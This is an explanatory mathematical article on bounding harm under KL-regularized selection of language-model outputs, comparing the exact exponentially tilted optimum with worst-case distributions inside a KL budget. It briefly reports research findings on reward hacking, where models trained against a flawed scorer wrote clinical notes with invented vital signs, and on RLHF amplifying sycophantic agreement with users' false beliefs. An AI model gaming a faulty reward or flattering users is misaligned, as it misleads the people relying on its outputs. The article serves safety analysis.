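# Harm guarantees for KL-regularized selection: the exponentially tilted optimum against arbitrary choices within the same KL budget

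## What are a tilted optimum, a KL budget and a harm guarantee?

KL-regularized selection chooses outputs to raise a score without straying far from a trusted probability distribution, such as that of a language model whose behaviour people already know. It penalizes moving away from that distribution because some bad outputs score well. A harm guarantee puts an upper limit on how often the process can produce harmful outputs, and it has to hold even though nobody can list those outputs in advance. How tight that limit is depends heavily on whether the process reaches the exact best trade-off between score and penalty, or merely stays within some total allowance of change.

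Developers run this kind of selection when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reports that the same objective underlies training on human preferences and on automatically checkable answers. Systems also select this way when they draw several answers from the original model and keep one based on its score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) treats this method as a low-compute approximation to the same optimum.

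The base distribution P assigns a probability P(x) to each possible output x. For a language model, x is a whole answer to a fixed prompt, so there are very many possible outputs, but the definitions here also work with only three. The objective r gives each output a score r(x). Selection turns P into another distribution Q over the same outputs, and E_Q[r] is the average score under Q, the sum of Q(x) r(x) over all x.

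The objective may be a faulty measure of what people want. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, with a second model scoring the notes for completeness. The scorer rewarded notes that record vital signs, including invented ones. The team tried to correct the scorer's rubric using eight labelled notes from the base model. Training against the revised scorer still raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% over 128 updates, as judged by another language model rather than a physician. Such notes are rare in the base model's output, so a small sample seldom includes one.

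### Density ratio and KL divergence

The most direct description of what selection has done to a single output is the density ratio, Q(x)/P(x). A ratio of 3 means that selection has made x three times likelier, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it has halved x's chances. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses all these ratios into one number by averaging their logarithms:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q(x)/P(x))]

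KL divergence is measured here in nats, using the natural logarithm. Suppose selection discards nine tenths of what the base would produce and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Every surviving output becomes ten times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 10, about 2.3 nats. Discarding only 7% gives about 0.073 nats.

The KL divergence averages the log density ratio over Q, so an output with a very large density ratio adds little to it if Q still rarely produces that output. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), raising an output's probability from a tiny p to a small α uses about α log(α/p) nats. Because p appears only inside the logarithm, an output that started out a thousand times rarer would need only 6.9α more nats.

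KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same. This follows from the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which holds for every positive number u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = P(x)/Q(x) and averaging over Q turns the left side into −KL(Q‖P). The right side becomes the total base probability of the outputs that Q can produce, minus 1, which is at most zero.

A KL budget is an upper limit k on KL(Q‖P), and the KL ball is the set of all distributions Q within this limit. Training with a KL penalty often amounts to training with a budget because, as Kwa and colleagues note, trainers commonly adjust the penalty's strength during training to keep the divergence near a target value.

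### The tilted optimum

The penalized objective combines the average score and the divergence:

J(Q) = E_Q[r] − T KL(Q‖P)

The positive number T is the temperature. The objective is the average score minus a penalty of T points for each nat of divergence from the base. At T = 1, moving one nat away from the base improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than one point. Lowering T reduces the penalty, so selection gets stronger.

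The best possible Q has a formula. Multiply each base probability by exp(r(x)/T), then divide by whatever makes the total 1 again:

Q*(x) = P(x) exp(r(x)/T) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(r/T)]

This is the tilted optimum, which can be computed directly on a finite list, without a training run. One experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 8,192 responses to each prompt, gave each an equal base probability, and calculated the tilted weights and KL divergence exactly on that pool.

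To see that nothing beats Q*, take any distribution Q and work out its divergence from Q* instead of from P. Since log Q*(x) = log P(x) + r(x)/T − log Z,

KL(Q‖Q*) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[r]/T + log Z

The first two terms on the right are just −J(Q)/T. Multiplying through by T and rearranging gives the identity on which most of the theory rests:

J(Q) = T log Z − T KL(Q‖Q*)

The term T log Z does not depend on Q. The other term subtracts something that is never negative and that vanishes only when Q equals Q*. So Q* is the unique best choice, its value is T log Z, and any other distribution falls short by exactly T KL(Q‖Q*), which is what makes the identity useful for optimizers that stop before the optimum. (A Q that gives some probability to an output outside P's list has infinite divergence, and J rules it out at once.)

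Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states the identity in this form, and Dandapanthula and colleagues include a three-line proof. In a separate note, *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Dymetman stresses that the result needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative, with no calculus or convexity theory. He also notes that physicists know Q* as a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, that control theorists arrived at the formula in the 2000s, and that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own. The only condition is that Z is finite, which always holds when the list of outputs is finite or the objective has an upper bound.

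The tilted optimum Q* also has the highest average score that its own KL budget allows. Let k = KL(Q*‖P), and take any Q in the ball of size k. The average score of Q is J(Q) + T KL(Q‖P), which is at most J(Q*) + Tk, the average score of Q*. The ball also contains many other distributions, though, and the KL divergence of a selection process is not enough to determine which of them it has produced.

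### Harm guarantees

Let H be the set of harmful outputs. If we could write H down, a filter would be enough and we wouldn't need a guarantee. Usually, people know or are willing to assume only the base harm rate, p = P(H). Roughly three million base samples with no harmful ones would support the assumption that p is at most one in a million at 95% confidence, provided that the people checking can recognize harm when they see it.

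A harm guarantee is then a number B such that Q(H) ≤ B for every set H whose base probability is at most p. The bound must hold wherever the harm falls, even if the harmful outputs are the ones that the faulty objective scores highest. A slightly more general version replaces the set with an unknown cost c(x) ≥ 0 and bounds the average cost under Q, given the average cost under the base.

A density-ratio cap, meaning a number M that Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds, gives such a bound. The average cost under Q equals the base average of c(x) times the density ratio, so it is at most M times the average cost under the base. If an analyst knows only the base average of the cost, no smaller multiplier works in general, because the cost may be concentrated on outputs where the ratio equals M.

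An early guarantee of this type concerns quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analysed in 2015. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks actions by score and samples from the top 10% in proportion to their base probabilities. Each of these actions becomes ten times likelier, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100 (MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper*, 2015).

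All these guarantees limit harm relative to the base. A tenfold cap lets a harm probability of one in a million rise to at most one in a hundred thousand, which many people would accept, but it also lets 3% rise to 30%.

### Three outputs, worked by hand

In this example, T = 1 and the base distribution has three kinds of output: ordinary, good and harmful. The objective gives ordinary outputs a score of 0 and gives good and harmful outputs the same score, 1.

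| | Ordinary | Good | Harmful | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective r | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Base P | 0.9 | 0.099999 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| P × exp(r) | 0.9 | 0.271826 | 0.0000027 | |
| Tilted optimum Q* | 0.768 | 0.232 | 0.0000023 | 0.073 |
| Another distribution | 0.892 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.073 |

The weights in the third row add up to Z = 1.1718, and dividing them by Z gives the tilted optimum. Ordinary outputs have a density ratio of 1/Z = 0.853, and the other two kinds have e/Z = 2.32. The KL divergence is therefore 0.768 × log 0.853 + 0.232 × log 2.32, or about 0.073 nats. This agrees with the identity, since the average score of 0.232 minus the divergence of 0.073 is 0.159, which equals log Z.

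Tilting has raised the probability of harm from 1 in a million to about 2.3 in a million. If the harmful outputs had been among the ordinary ones instead, their probability would have fallen to 0.85 in a million, and a mixture of the two kinds would land in between. So 2.3 in a million is a harm guarantee for this Q*, whichever outputs are harmful. Tilting also leaves the odds between outputs with equal scores unchanged, so the high-scoring group still has one harmful output for every 99,999 good ones. The harmful output becomes more likely only because the whole high-scoring group does, and that group already had a tenth of the probability.

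Lowering the temperature increases both the harm and the divergence. At T = 2 the harm is 1.5 in a million and the divergence is 0.015 nats. At T = 0.5 they are 4.5 in a million and 0.41 nats. As T approaches zero, the tilted optimum approaches the base distribution restricted to outputs with score 1, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Harm then approaches 10 in a million and the divergence approaches log 10. Harm stays below 10 in a million in this example because a tenth of the base probability has the top score. If only the harmful output had scored 1, a low enough temperature would have put nearly all the probability on it.

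Milder versions of that case occur with real models. Dandapanthula and colleagues took trivia questions on which the user had stated a wrong belief, and allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's. The base model gave the user's answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting towards a judge that favoured agreement with the user, at T = 0.25, raised that rate to 37.7%.

The last row of the table has the same KL divergence from the base as the tilted optimum, 0.073 nats, which is also the divergence from discarding about 7% of the base's outputs. It keeps ordinary and good outputs in the same proportions as the base and moves a little probability onto the harmful one. This adds little divergence because the divergence per unit of probability grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Harm is about 0.9%, roughly 9,000 times the base rate and 3,900 times the rate under the tilted optimum.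 This distribution does worse than the base on the penalized objective, with a J of 0.035 against 0.1. But a KL budget of 0.073 nats permits it, so a guarantee that rests on the budget alone has to allow for it. How much worse can the distributions in a KL ball get, and which property of the exact optimum rules them out?

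## How much harm can an arbitrary choice within a KL budget do?

A KL budget of 0.125 nats, the amount needed to discard about 12% of the base's outputs, can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most about 1.45%, roughly 14,500 times the base rate. Finding this maximum over all distributions on the possible outputs reduces to solving one equation with one unknown.

### Two outcomes are enough

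Let H be a harmful set with base probability p, and let Q be any distribution that gives H probability q. The KL divergence of Q from the base is the base average of u log u, where u is the ratio of Q's density to the base density. Because u log u is convex, its average over a group of outputs is at least its value at the group's average ratio (Jensen's inequality). The average ratio is q/p inside H and (1 − q)/(1 − p) outside it. Replacing every ratio with its group's average therefore keeps the probability of harm at q and cannot increase the divergence. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) proves this step for a family of divergences.

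What remains is the divergence between two biased coins:

d(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Every Q in the KL ball of size k satisfies d(q, p) ≤ k. As q increases from p to 1, d(q, p) increases from 0 to log(1/p), so for k below log(1/p) the largest harm probability the ball allows is the q above p where d(q, p) = k. A budget of log(1/p) or more, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million harm, allows a Q under which harm is certain. The worst-case q also increases with p, so replacing p with an upper limit on the base harm rate still gives a valid bound.

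The distribution that reaches this q multiplies the probability of every harmful output by q/p and that of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). With p = 0.000001 and k = 0.125, each harmful output becomes about 14,500 times as likely, and every other output becomes about 1.5% less likely. Harmless samples from this distribution look exactly like harmless samples from the base. The last row of the three-output table above has the same form, so its 0.9% is the most harm possible within a budget of 0.073 nats.

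### Rarity gives little protection

Rearranging d(q, p) = k gives

q log(1/p) = k + h(q) + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Hold k fixed and let p shrink towards zero. The right side stays bounded while log(1/p) grows without limit, so q has to shrink too. Then h(q) and the last term vanish, which leaves

q ≈ k / log(1/p)

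Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive the same limit.

The formula k/log(1/p) comes from a mixture that draws from the base most of the time but, with a small probability w, draws from the harmful outputs instead. Always drawing from the harmful outputs would give a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the base. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most w log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million harm and a weight of 0.9%, that bound is 0.009 × 13.8, or about 0.125 nats. Setting w = k/log(1/p) keeps the mixture within the budget k at every p, so k/log(1/p) is a lower bound on the worst case as well as its limit.

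The exact worst case is noticeably higher than the floor at realistic base rates. At one in a million, h(q) is 0.076 nats, more than half the size of the budget itself, and it only fades slowly. For k = 0.125:

| Base harm rate p | Floor k/log(1/p) | Exact worst case q | Times the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1.8% | 4.4% | 44 |
| 1 in a million | 0.90% | 1.45% | 14,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60% | 0.84% | 8.4 million |
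| 1 in a trillion | 0.45% | 0.58% | 5.8 billion |

With a budget of 0.125 nats, cutting the base harm rate from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the worst-case harm rate by a factor of only 1.7. Checking the base more carefully therefore improves the guarantee only a little. Three million clean samples from the base support a limit of about 1.45% on harm, and three billion would lower it to 0.84%. Keeping the worst case at one in a million under the same budget would require a base harm rate of about 1 in 10^54,000.

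Tightening the budget works better, but the budget has to become tiny. At p = 0.000001, a budget of 0.01 nats still allows harm 0.16% of the time. The budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats to keep harm within ten times the base rate by itself, and about 0.0000004 nats to keep it within twice the base rate. The tilted optimum in the three-output example stayed within 2.3 times the base rate with a KL divergence of 0.073 nats.

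A KL budget can still give a useful guarantee if the base harm rate is extremely small compared with the budget. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2015) gives an example, an algorithm that finds clusters in random graphs. On graphs from the standard model, with m edges on average, the algorithm's chance of failure p shrinks exponentially in m. The paper then lets the graph come from any distribution whose divergence from the standard model is at most a small constant times m. This budget grows with m, but so does log(1/p), and the ratio of the two stays small. The proof uses a general bound: under any distribution within a budget of k nats, an event with base probability p has probability at most the larger of 2k/log(2/p) and e√(2p). For the one-in-a-million example, the bound is 1.72%, close to the exact 1.45%.

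Pinsker's inequality, the bound people usually try first, is much looser here. It limits the rise in any event's probability to √(k/2), which is 25 percentage points at k = 0.125, whatever the base rate. This is 17 times the true worst case for a one-in-a-million harm and 30 times that for a one-in-a-billion harm. The inequality holds because d(q, p) and its slope in q are both zero at q = p, while its curvature, 1/(q(1 − q)), is always at least 4, so d(q, p) is at least 2(q − p)². It is loose for rare harms because it uses only this minimum curvature, and the actual curvature is close to 4 only when q is near one half. At q = 1.45%, the curvature is about 70. For an event with a base probability of 50%, the exact worst case is 74.5%, close to Pinsker's 75%.

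Most of this comes from the logarithm in KL divergence. Aigner-Horev and colleagues compare KL with divergences based on a power of the density ratio u, such as the chi-squared divergence, normalized as half the base average of (u − 1)². Under a limit of 0.125 on that divergence, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm could rise to at most about 0.05%, and cutting the base rate a thousandfold would lower the worst case about 32-fold. As the event gets rarer, the ratio of the worst case under KL to the worst case under any fixed divergence of this kind keeps growing.

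### Costs of different sizes

Harms also differ in severity, so let c(x) ≥ 0 be the cost of output x. The worst-case expected cost over the KL ball has a formula of its own:

max of E_Q[c] over KL(Q‖P) ≤ k = inf over a > 0 of { a log E_P[exp(c/a)] + a k }

Optimizing over distributions usually involves a huge or infinite number of variables. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of decision-making against worst-case distributions, develops the general theory for replacing such a problem with a dual problem in a few variables. For a KL ball, the only variable left is *a*.

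The identity behind the tilted optimum proves the formula in a few lines. Put the cost c in the place of the objective and a in the place of the temperature. For any Q,

E_Q[c] = a log E_P[exp(c/a)] + a KL(Q‖P) − a KL(Q‖Q_a)

where Q_a is the base distribution tilted by the cost, proportional to P(x) exp(c(x)/a). The last term is never positive, and KL(Q‖P) is at most k, so the right side is at most a log E_P[exp(c/a)] + a k. This limit holds for every positive a, and the infimum picks the tightest one. If a is such that Q_a uses exactly k nats, both inequalities become equalities for Q = Q_a, so the limit is exact and Q_a attains it. When the cost is bounded, such an a exists unless k is large enough to put all the probability on the costliest outputs, and in that case the worst case is simply the maximum cost.

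The worst distribution in a KL ball is also an exponential tilt of the base, but by the cost instead of the objective, so the tilted form alone does not make a distribution safe. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, prove that this worst distribution is unique and use it to test whether a decision is robust to errors in the statistical model behind it.

For a plain harm probability, the cost is 1 on H and 0 elsewhere, and the formula gives the same answer as before. The best a is about 0.104, where the two terms are 0.15% and 1.30%, for a total of 1.45%. A poorly chosen a still gives a valid but looser limit, such as 2.5% at a = 0.2.

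Suppose an output does minor damage (harm 1) with base probability 1% and severe damage (harm 1,000) with base probability one in a million. The average harm under the base is 0.011, and ten elevenths of it comes from minor damage. With a KL budget of 0.125 nats, the worst-case average harm is about 14.6, over 1,300 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from severe damage. Making severe damage ten times as harmful would raise the worst case about tenfold, but making it ten times rarer would lower the worst case by less than a fifth.

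Estimating the formula from samples is risky for the same reason. When p is one in a million, 10,000 samples from the base contain no harmful output 99% of the time. The estimate of E_P[exp(c/a)] is then exactly 1, and the formula returns a worst case of zero because a can be arbitrarily small. Watson and Holmes, who reweight samples in this way, caution that the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the tilt gets stronger. They also show that the worst-case cost initially rises with the strength of the tilt, 1/a, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost. For a one-in-a-million harm that rate is only one in a million, so a local check gives no indication of the cost at a strength of 9.6, where the worst case occurs.

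### Heavy-tailed costs

If the cost has no upper limit, the worst case can be infinite however small the KL budget is. Whether this happens depends on the tail of the cost, not on the tail of the objective that selection is meant to raise.

The mixture from earlier shows how this happens. Pick a threshold t and let p_t be the base probability that the cost is at least t. Moving a weight of k/log(1/p_t) onto those outputs stays within the budget and makes the expected cost at least

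t k / log(1/p_t)

This expression levels off as t grows if p_t shrinks exponentially in t, because log(1/p_t) then grows in proportion to t. If p_t shrinks more slowly, the expression grows without limit. Suppose that p_t = 1/t² for t above 1, a power law whose average cost under the base is 2. With k = 0.125, a threshold of 1,000 gives an expected cost of at least 9, a threshold of a million gives at least 4,500, and a threshold of a billion gives at least 3 million. With a budget a million times smaller, the expected cost still grows without limit, but it takes larger thresholds to reach the same values. The dual formula also gives no finite limit, because E_P[exp(c/a)] is infinite for every a.

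Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that such a ball even contains single distributions whose average cost is infinite. If any distribution with an infinite average has finite divergence from the base, mixing a small enough amount of it into the base gives a distribution that fits within any positive KL budget and still has an infinite average. They find that this happens when the base is a power law, a lognormal distribution or a Weibull distribution with a heavier than exponential tail. Exponential tails are the boundary case, where a distribution of finite entropy has finite divergence from the base if and only if its average is finite.

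These are common models of loss. Kruse and colleagues note that the lognormal is a default in insurance and banking regulation. Their example concerns radiation from solar flares, which matters for spacecraft design and crew safety. They take a Weibull distribution that other researchers had fitted to such an event, restrict it to the most severe 5% of outcomes, and find that the worst case under KL is infinite.

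Capping the harm makes the worst case finite. Watson and Holmes consider a cap reasonable for almost all applied problems, and suggest that even financial losses could have a limit as large as the GDP of the United States. But the worst case then depends largely on the cap. In the power-law example, a cap of a million gives a worst case of at least 4,500, and a cap of a billion gives at least 3 million. Kruse and colleagues object that where to cut off the distribution is always somewhat arbitrary, and instead propose a family of divergences that penalize large density ratios more heavily than KL does. A harm probability avoids this problem because it is the average of a quantity that never exceeds 1, but damage in money or lives may have no such natural limit.

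## What does tilting by a bounded objective guarantee?

If the objective is bounded, no output is more than exp(s) times as likely under the tilted optimum as under the base, where s is the objective's highest value minus its lowest, divided by the temperature T. For a grader that marks answers from 1 to 10, the range is 9, so at T = 3 no answer becomes more than exp(3), or about 20, times as likely. The limit covers every output, including ones nobody has thought of, and it holds however badly the grader marks.

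### Why no output can gain more than exp(s)

Dividing the formula for Q* by P(x) leaves the density ratio:

Q*(x)/P(x) = exp(r(x)/T) / Z

Z is the base average of exp(r/T), and an average lies between the smallest and the largest of the values that go into it. So Z is somewhere between exp(min r/T) and exp(max r/T), and the numerator is too. The ratio can't exceed the largest possible numerator over the smallest possible Z, which is exp((max r − min r)/T). It can't fall below the smallest numerator over the largest Z either, so

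exp(−s) ≤ Q*(x)/P(x) ≤ exp(s)

No single tilt reaches both ends of the range, because the highest ratio is always exp(s) times the lowest: Z cancels when we divide one by the other. In the three-output example, where s is 1, the highest and lowest ratios are 2.32 and 0.853, which differ by a factor of e.

Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 points to every score multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor and leaves Q* unchanged. For a language model, each prompt has its own list of answers and its own Z, so scores may be much higher overall on some prompts than on others. The range only has to cover the gap between the highest and lowest scores for answers to the same prompt.

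### The odds of a harmful event

Multiplying p by exp(s) already gives a harm guarantee, but a sharper one follows from looking at odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Let A be the base average of exp(r/T) among the harmful outputs, and B the same average among all the others. Then Z = pA + (1 − p)B, and the probability of harm under the tilted optimum is pA/Z. The odds of harm are

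Q*(H) / (1 − Q*(H)) = (p / (1 − p)) × (A/B)

Tilting therefore multiplies the base odds by A/B. Both averages lie between exp(min r/T) and exp(max r/T), so A/B is at most exp(s). Turning odds back into a probability gives

Q*(H) ≤ p exp(s) / (1 − p + p exp(s))

An objective that scores 1 on harm and 0 on everything else reaches this limit exactly, because A is then exp(s) and B is 1. Nobody would choose such an objective on purpose, but a guarantee that holds wherever the harm falls must cover it, so no lower limit is valid for every objective with the same s.

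For rare harms the two bounds nearly agree. With p at one in a million and s = 10, multiplying p by e^s gives 2.20% and the odds bound gives 2.16%. They differ a lot for common harms. At s = 5, a harm with a base probability of 1% gets a useless limit of 148% from multiplying and 60% from the odds bound. The 60% can actually occur, so the same setting that keeps a one-in-a-million harm below 0.015% can make a 1% harm the most common outcome.

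The odds bound also holds for averages over many prompts. The bound is concave in p, so evaluating it at the average base harm rate gives an upper bound on the average harm rate after selection. It also implies a minimum s for any observed increase in odds. In the trivia test of Dandapanthula and colleagues, tilting raised the odds of agreement with the user's wrong answer 19-fold, which an exact tilt can do only if s is at least 2.9.

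Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this kind of agreement with a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training on human preferences. They write the change in an event's probability as

Q*(H) − p = p (1 − p) (A − B) / Z

The event becomes more likely exactly when A is larger than B. They conclude that the amplification is effectively eliminated when the base model is confident, because the factor p(1 − p) is then almost zero. That is right for moderate values of s, but (A − B)/Z can be nearly as large as exp(s). At s = 10 it can reach about 21,500, which is enough to raise an event's probability from one in a million to 2%.

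### Costs of any size

Any density-ratio cap limits the growth of the expected cost by the same factor, so for every cost c(x) ≥ 0

E_Q*[c] ≤ exp(s) E_P[c]

This guarantee requires the objective to be bounded, but not the cost. The power-law cost whose worst case was infinite over every KL ball has a base average of 2, so at s = 1 its average under the tilted optimum is at most 5.4. In the example with minor and severe damage, the base average of 0.011 can rise to at most 0.030, whereas the KL ball of 0.125 nats allowed an average of 14.6.

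Costs that can be negative, because some outputs do good, need a different bound. Benefits and costs may average to zero under the base, and selection can still favour the costly outputs. The density ratio differs from 1 by at most exp(s) − 1, so the expected cost rises by at most (exp(s) − 1) times the base average of |c|. *Concentration Bounds for High Sensitivity Functions Through Differential Privacy* (Nissim and Stemmer, 2017) proves a bound of the same form for any procedure whose probability ratios stay within a fixed factor exp(ε), and uses the simpler multiplier 4ε for ε up to 1.

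### The exact cap is often much lower

The factor exp(s) comes from the worst case for Z, in which nearly all of the base's outputs have the lowest score. The exact cap is the density ratio of the top-scoring outputs, exp(max r/T)/Z, and there are two easy ways to limit it without computing Z.

The exponential function is convex, so Z is at least exp(E_P[r]/T) by Jensen's inequality. The cap is then at most exp((max r − E_P[r])/T), which replaces the full range with the distance from the base's average score to the top. Also, the top-scoring outputs alone contribute P(top) × exp(max r/T) to Z, where P(top) is their total base probability. Dividing by that contribution shows that the cap is at most 1/P(top). In the three-output example P(top) is a tenth, so this second limit is 10 at every temperature:

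| Temperature T | exp(s) | exp((max r − E_P[r])/T) | Exact cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 6.05 | 4.51 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 90 | 9.43 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 8,103 | 10.0 |

As the temperature falls to zero, the exact cap rises towards 1/P(top) and never passes it, while exp(s) grows without limit.

With a fine-grained score, a single output of negligible probability may have the maximum score, which makes 1/P(top) enormous. But the outputs that score within *a* points of the maximum together contribute at least their total base probability times exp((max r − a)/T) to Z, so the cap is at most exp(a/T) divided by that probability. If 1% of the base's outputs score within T points of the maximum, no output becomes more than about 272 times likelier, however low the other 99% score.

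We can also estimate Z by scoring samples from the base. If the sample misses rare high scorers, the estimate of Z is too low and the cap is too high, so the usual error is on the safe side. (Estimates of the worst case over a KL ball err in the unsafe direction.) The estimate of Z can also be too high, which makes the cap too low, but Markov's inequality limits this error. The estimate is an average of positive numbers with expected value Z, so it exceeds 20Z at most 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the true cap is at most 20 times the estimated one, whatever the distribution of scores.

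The loose factor exp(s) becomes nearly exact when high scores are rare under the base. Suppose the objective is a pass-or-fail score and one base answer in 10,000 passes. At T = 0.1 the cap is about 6,900. If only one answer in a million passes, the cap is about 21,600, close to the full exp(10). A tilt can therefore make some outputs far likelier when the task is hard. If some of the rare passing answers exploit a flaw in the test, the tilt raises their probability by the same factor as it does for legitimate answers.

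### How fast expected cost grows

How much of the cap a given cost actually uses depends on how the cost relates to the objective. Write b = 1/T for the strength of the tilt and Q_b for the tilted distribution at that strength. The expected cost is E_P[c exp(br)]/Z. As b increases, the numerator changes at the rate E_P[c r exp(br)] and Z changes at the rate E_P[r exp(br)]. The quotient rule then gives

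d/db E_{Q_b}[c] = E_{Q_b}[c r] − E_{Q_b}[c] E_{Q_b}[r] = Cov_{Q_b}(c, r)

Expected cost rises while costly outputs tend to score above the current average and falls while they tend to score below it. Dividing the covariance of cost and score by the expected cost gives the proportional growth rate. This rate is the cost-weighted average score minus the unweighted average score, so it can't exceed max r − min r. From b = 0 to b = 1/T, the logarithm of the expected cost therefore grows by at most s, which again bounds the increase in expected cost by a factor of exp(s). The increase comes close to this bound only if the costly outputs score near the maximum and nearly all the probability stays on outputs scoring near the minimum along the whole path.

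Now suppose that cost is unrelated to the objective, meaning that the average cost under the base is the same at every score level. Tilting doesn't change the relative odds of equally scored outputs, so the average cost stays the same at every temperature, even when some density ratios are in the thousands. For example, if harmful outputs are equally common at every score level and have probability one in a million under the base, they have the same probability after tilting.

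A zero covariance under the base is a weaker condition, since it only makes the initial slope zero. Shapira and colleagues show that the total change in any bounded measure of behaviour equals Cov_P(c, exp(r/T))/Z, which is approximately Cov_P(c, r)/T when selection is weak. A behaviour then becomes more common if the outputs that show it have a higher average score than the rest. Such gaps were common in their experiments, and the behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. When selection is stronger, the average score predicts the change poorly, because exp(r/T) gives increasing weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few very high-scoring outputs can reverse the direction of the change.

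Suppose that harmless outputs all score 0.2, while 90% of harmful outputs score 0 and the other 10% score 1. Harmful outputs then score only 0.1 on average, and weak selection reduces harm. At T = 1 the harm rate is 4% below the base rate, but at T = 0.5 it is 10% above, and at T = 0.1 it is about 300 times the base rate. Someone who tested this objective only at T = 1 would conclude that selection makes the system safer. For a harm as rare as one in a million, even that test would need too many samples to be practical, whereas the bound through exp(s) needs no samples of harm.

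### The same distribution in privacy research

Privacy researchers use the same distribution for a different purpose and have studied its properties in detail. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results computed from people's data. A procedure meets it at level ε if changing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor exp(ε). When ε is small, someone who sees the result learns little about whether any particular person was in the data.

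Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar's exponential mechanism meets this standard while picking a good option from a list, such as the most popular article on a website. It gives each option y a score u(x, y) computed from the data x, and picks y with probability proportional to exp(ε u(x, y)/(2Δ)). The sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's data can change any option's score. This is a tilted optimum with a uniform base and T = 2Δ/ε.

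The privacy guarantee comes from comparing the mechanism's output distributions on two datasets, x and x′, that differ in one person's data. The distribution for x is a tilt of the distribution for x′, with the change in score, u(x, y) − u(x′, y), as the objective. That change lies between −Δ and Δ, so its range is at most 2Δ, and 2Δ/T = ε. The privacy guarantee is therefore the density-ratio cap exp(s) with s = ε and the distribution without the person's data as the base. The cap covers every event at once, which matters because a privacy analyst can't list the results that might give someone away, just as a safety analyst can't list the harmful outputs.

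Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, identified a stronger property called bounded range, which means that the logarithms of the ratios all lie in one interval of width ε. This is another form of the odds bound. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, argue that the mechanism's definition should use the range of the change in score in place of Δ, and Jinshuo Dong (2020) gives the same advice on his blog. The paper constructs a score whose sensitivity jumps from 1 to 11 when the same amount is added to every option, although the range and the mechanism's output don't change. If adding a reader can only raise an article's count by 0 or 1, the range is 1 instead of 2, and half the temperature gives the same privacy.

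Comparing two tilts of the same base is also useful in the theory of language-model training. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) considers reward functions learned from data. With enough data, each learned reward is within T of the true reward on every possible answer, apart from a constant for each prompt. Two such rewards then differ by at most 2T in either direction, again apart from a constant, so their difference varies by at most 4T across answers. The distributions they produce therefore have density ratios of at most exp(4), about 55.

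### How much KL divergence a tilt can spend

A bounded objective also limits how far the tilted optimum can move from the base in KL divergence. Because log Q_b(x)/P(x) is b r(x) − log Z, the divergence is b E_{Q_b}[r] − log Z. When b increases, log Z grows at the rate E_{Q_b}[r]. The average score E_{Q_b}[r] grows at a rate equal to the variance of r under Q_b, by the covariance formula with r in place of the cost. The terms in E_{Q_b}[r] cancel, leaving

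d/db KL(Q_b‖P) = b Var_{Q_b}(r)

The variance of a variable is at most its mean squared distance from any fixed point. Take the midpoint of the range, from which no score is further than (max r − min r)/2. The variance is therefore at most (max r − min r)²/4, and adding up b times this limit from b = 0 to 1/T gives

KL(Q*‖P) ≤ s²/8

Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, give a short proof of the same limit, simplified from one by Mark Cesar and Ryan Rogers. They apply Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the average exponential of a bounded variable, to the log density ratio L. Since L lies in an interval of width s, the average of exp(−L) under Q* is at most exp(−E_Q*[L] + s²/8). That average equals 1 because exp(−L) is P(x)/Q*(x), so E_Q*[L], which is the KL divergence, is at most s²/8. The earlier analysis used only the fact that L lies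 between −s and s, an interval twice as wide, and gave s²/2. The factor of four matters to privacy analysts because they add up divergences over many queries, and *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) recommends working with bounded range for that reason.

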